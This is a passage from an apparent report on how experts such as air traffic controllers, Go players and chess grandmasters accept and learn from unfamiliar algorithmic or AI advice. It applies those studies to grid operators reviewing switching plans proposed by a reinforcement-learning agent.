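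In interviews afterwards, the controllers said they hadn't recognised their own solutions. The table gives the results as standardised agreement scores, where 0 is the average and 1 is one standard deviation above it.

| | Own earlier solution | Colleague's solution |
|---|---|---|
| Advice shown | 256 | 256 |
| Accepted | 192 (75.0%) | 145 (56.6%) |
| Agreement with the advice | +0.234 | −0.234 |
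| Average response time | 4.9 s | 5.9 s |
| Response time when accepting | 4.4 s | 5.0 s |
| Response time when refusing | 6.0 s | 7.2 s |

Controllers were less willing to accept solutions unlike their own, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.005). But they accepted more than half of their colleagues' solutions. They also took longest over the colleagues' solutions that they refused, which suggests that they weren't refusing reflexively.

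Busy traffic raised acceptance from 57.0 to 74.6 per cent, almost as much as a matching solution did. Westin suggests that controllers under time pressure may not have evaluated the advice fully. This did no harm in the experiment, because all the advice resolved the conflict. In a grid control room, a high acceptance rate during a busy period could mean that operators had stopped checking the advice.

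Controllers can be familiar with a solution they wouldn't choose themselves. One who would turn the first aircraft right has surely turned other aircraft left. A colleague's solution is therefore like a grid split that another shift prefers, which is much less strange than one nobody has made. The researchers had also told the controllers that the advice would always resolve the conflict, and the display marked which headings were safe. An operator looking at a new split has no such guarantee. Operators would probably refuse untried splits more often than these controllers refused their colleagues' solutions, and they would have better reason to.

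### Why a controller might refuse the controller's own solution

The controllers' 64 refusals of their own solutions show how often experts refuse advice for reasons other than its being different, which matters for any trial of new switching actions. At the same rate, the controllers would have refused 64 of their colleagues' solutions even if the difference hadn't bothered them. They actually refused 111, so dissimilarity explains roughly 47 of those refusals, or about two in five. If operators refused 43 per cent of an agent's unfamiliar splits, one would need to know how many routine splits they refuse when a tool proposes them before attributing those refusals to unfamiliarity.

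The instructions may account for some of the 64. The researchers told the controllers that the advice wasn't always the best available and encouraged them to find their own preferred solutions.

Controllers may also not always solve the same conflict the same way. *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance* (Westin, Borst and Hilburn, 2015) reported on 14 Swedish controllers who each solved the same disguised conflict four times. Ten followed the same broad approach every time, such as changing both aircraft, but only three consistently turned the same aircraft to the right. A grid operator might similarly always relieve a certain line by splitting the same substation, but vary which lines go on which busbar. A tool that treated last winter's exact configuration as the operator's preference could then propose something the operator no longer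 wanted.

A general dislike of automation seems a weaker explanation. Five of the Swedish controllers received some advice labelled as coming from a controller and some labelled as automated. In questionnaires they slightly preferred the human source, but according to Westin's thesis this preference didn't appear in the simulation. Five people are too few to rule out a moderate bias.

The refusals also suggest a limit to what a list of familiar actions can achieve. Controllers accepted only 75 per cent of the advice copied from their own past work. Westin doesn't expect matched advice to be any better than the person's own solutions, so a perfectly matched agent would never propose the new switching actions it was built to find. Westin thinks matching may be most useful for gaining acceptance while a tool is new. A control room could likewise start with splits its operators know and add untried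 ones once they have seen the tool perform. But Westin also warns that matching can raise trust regardless of how well a system works. Operators who came to trust a tool because it agreed with them would have learned little about whether its unusual proposals were sound.

### Advice from a learning agent

Later experiments found smaller effects. Westin, Borst and Hilburn (2016) found in *Automation Transparency and Personalized Decision Support* that 14 Swedish participants also accepted their own solutions more often, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The sample was too small to confirm or refute the Irish result. Nine of the participants were also trainees, who may have less settled habits for advice to match.

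A larger study comes closer to the situation in this field, because some of the advice came from an RL agent. Westin, Borst and colleagues, in *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, recruited 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden and analysed data from 32. They averaged about 21 years of experience in Italy and 17 in Sweden. Each received three kinds of advice on the same conflicts:

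- Personal advice followed the controller's own earlier solutions.
- Group advice came from a neural network trained on the solutions of all the participants.
- Optimised advice came from an RL agent that ignored the controllers' preferences. It adjusted the settings of a standard algorithm to keep aircraft apart with as little deviation from their routes as possible.

The kind of advice affected how readily controllers accepted it, how much they agreed with it and how similar they thought it was to their own solution. Their response to the RL agent's advice depended particularly on the separation it aimed for. Controllers whose preferred safety margin was closer to the agent's responded more positively.

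For grid operators, the equivalent of this margin is probably the spare capacity left on the lines. Suppose an agent proposes a new split that brings the worst line down to 98 per cent of its limit, but operators prefer to stay below 90. An operator who refuses may be objecting to the load on that line rather than to the split itself. The designers could set the agent's target to 90 per cent and see whether the operator still refuses. Changing the target would be a much less drastic remedy than restricting the agent to known actions.

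The study also shows how hard it would be to build a personal agent for each grid operator. Each controller had solved 36 conflicts beforehand, but this was too little data to train reliable personal models, so the researchers based the personal advice on patterns they found in each controller's solutions. A grid operator may take years to deal with 36 comparable cases of serious congestion.

### Go players after AlphaGo

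In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program by Google's DeepMind, beat a former world champion at the board game Go. Some of its moves seemed bizarre to professionals. Shin, Kim and colleagues examined whether professionals played differently afterward in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023). They analyzed more than 5.8 million moves from games played between 1950 and 2021, covering only the first 60 moves of each game.

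To measure quality, they had a program called KataGo estimate the chance of winning after the player's move and after its own best move. A move scores 100 minus the difference in percentage points. If KataGo's move would win 55 per cent of the time and the player's 52 per cent, the player's move scores 97.

Each game's novelty score was 60 minus the number of the first move that produced a sequence not found in any earlier game, so an earlier move gave a higher score. If a new sequence first appeared at move 10, the game scored 50.

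The quality of Go players' moves changed little in the 66 years before AlphaGo, then rose sharply. Players also began to leave known sequences earlier. Before strong Go programs appeared, novel moves, meaning those that first departed from a known sequence, scored 0.61 points lower on average than other moves, after adjusting for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards, other moves scored 0.60 points higher than before and novel moves 1.11 points higher, which narrowed the gap to about 0.09 points.

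So novel moves came much closer to the other moves in quality, but did not surpass them. The "other" moves include everything played after the game has left known sequences, so this comparison isn't between new moves and well-known ones. Shin and colleagues leave open whether the programs improved play by making players more adventurous.

Players did more than memorise the program's answers. About 60 per cent of their moves differed from KataGo's choice, and those moves also improved. Moves 21 to 50 improved as well, even though nearly every game has by then reached a position that no one has seen before. Players also replied better after an opponent departed from the program's preferred line. This matters for the grid because an operator who had only memorised one agent's split for one forecast would gain little from it on a different day.

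Access to a program seems to have mattered more than seeing its moves. According to the review *Computers and chess masters*, the quality of Go play stayed fairly stable until a free program became available in early 2017, nearly a year after AlphaGo's victory. It then rose by two percentage points in less than two years. Go players serving in the Korean army, who had no access to the program, didn't improve significantly. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020) also concludes that observing a program's reasoning processes seems to improve people's decisions. Players with their own copy can try the move they would have made and see how the program responds. An operator who sees only an agent's ranked proposals is closer to the position of Go players before the free program was released, who could study AlphaGo's moves but not test their own against it.

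The review also reports that younger players improved considerably more than older ones. TenneT gave GridOptions to its senior operators, who may be best at spotting bad plans. If the same pattern holds for grid operators, they would be slower than their younger colleagues to learn from the tool's good plans.

Go players had an unusually strong reason to learn from the programs. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* reports that no human has passed an Elo rating of 3,900, while a later version of AlphaGo reached 5,185. By the standard Elo formula, the best human would win about one game in 1,600 against it. A player can therefore reasonably assume that a program's strange move is good and try to work out why. There is no comparable proof that any RL agent runs a real grid better than operators do, so an operator can't assume the same of a strange split.

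### Teaching grandmasters new ideas

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried to teach unfamiliar ideas from AlphaZero, an RL program that taught itself chess without human games. They searched its neural network for patterns of activity that separate the lines of play it selects from those it rejects, and treated each pattern as a concept.

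The researchers kept only concepts that could help a weaker version of AlphaZero choose better moves in new positions, which removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. They then removed 27.1 per cent of the remainder because those concepts fitted human games as well as they fitted AlphaZero's.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, each solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then solved new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

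| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, the grandmasters improved from 13 of 52 to 24 of 51, or from 25 to 47 per cent. (The paper gives the fourth grandmaster's gain as 6 percentage points, but it works out to 9 from these counts.) Results improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

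This is a large gain from about a dozen worked examples each, but it is less certain than the paper suggests. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. Scores rose on eight concepts, stayed level on three and fell on two, so the standard error between concepts can't be below about 0.32. The gain would probably still be more than chance, but there was no comparison group, and the second set of puzzles may have been easier. The grandmasters may also have just learned to look for odd moves, a possibility that Schut and colleagues raise.

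In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it elsewhere, which provoked the opponent into advancing a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The advanced pawn makes a later queen sacrifice work, but the detour can look like a wasted move to an expert who doesn't know the idea. An operator editing an agent's plan could easily delete a switching step that looks just as redundant.

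All the test positions were examples of the concepts, so the study couldn't show whether the grandmasters would also use the new ideas in positions where they didn't apply. Misapplying an idea in chess can lose a game. An operator who had learned that splitting a substation relieves a certain line would also need to learn when the split would cut off a generator.

### When a better solution doesn't last

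People can benefit from an algorithm's solution without passing it on. In *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* (Brinkmann, Gezerli and colleagues, 2022), 177 people recruited online looked for the highest-scoring route through a small network, where some steps earned points and others lost them. People tend to avoid a route that begins with a large loss, even if it leads to gains later.

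The participants formed chains of eight, and each watched the previous player's route before choosing their own. In half the chains, the second player was an algorithm with the opposite tendency. The next person did better after seeing its route, but the benefit soon disappeared down the chain. People copied a route less faithfully if it went against their dislike of early losses.

The participants were not experts, had 15 seconds per route and played each network only once. Still, control room operators also pass knowledge on to each other. One operator may learn an effective new split from an agent, while the colleague on the next shift sees only that it opens two couplers and takes a lot of switching before it helps. A written record of why the split worked, and practice for the whole team, would make it less likely to be forgotten when the first operator leaves.

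Familiar solutions can also stop experts from looking further. Shin and colleagues cite research on chess masters showing that experts can fail to adopt a better unfamiliar option when they know a workable familiar one. Grid operators are often in this position because redispatch is usually a workable alternative to a new split.

### Practice in a grid simulator

A Go player can replay a position and immediately see what the other move would have done, but an operator usually faces a real situation only once. If the operator chooses redispatch and the evening passes without trouble, nobody learns whether the agent's split would have been cheaper or would have caused an overload.

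A training simulator could supply much of this missing practice. The operator could plan a past day by hand, then run the agent's plan on the same day and compare the two after each possible failure. A simulator can also repeat rare cases. If an outage happens twice a year and one of 20 operators handles it each time, each operator handles it about once in ten years. In a simulator, the operator could work through a dozen versions of it in a day or two, about as many examples as each grandmaster studied.

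But operators can also learn bad habits from a simulator. If it follows the N-0 rules on which most competition agents trained, operators would learn that the split in the two-line example has no downside. Engineers would have to study the new configurations before anyone practised them. The exercises should also include days on which the split the agent usually proposes is wrong, so that operators also learn its limits.

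This kind of practice would help most with day-ahead planning, where operators have hours to think, as Go players do when they study. The experiments on controllers are a better guide to proposals made minutes before an overload. Training might still help there if it let operators see the split work and fail many times beforehand.

The controllers' experiment could be repeated with grid operators, perhaps by AI4REALNET, which works in both fields. Operators would see their own earlier plans, a colleague's plans and, as a third kind of advice, plans that nobody had used, all checked beforehand and presented as the agent's. If they accepted 75 per cent of their own plans, 57 per cent of the colleague's and 55 per cent of the unused ones, unfamiliarity would hardly matter beyond the ordinary preference for one's own solution. It would matter a great deal if acceptance of the unused plans fell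 to 20 per cent. Repeating the test after a month of simulator practice, with some faulty plans mixed in, would show whether operators had learned to judge the new actions or only to accept them.
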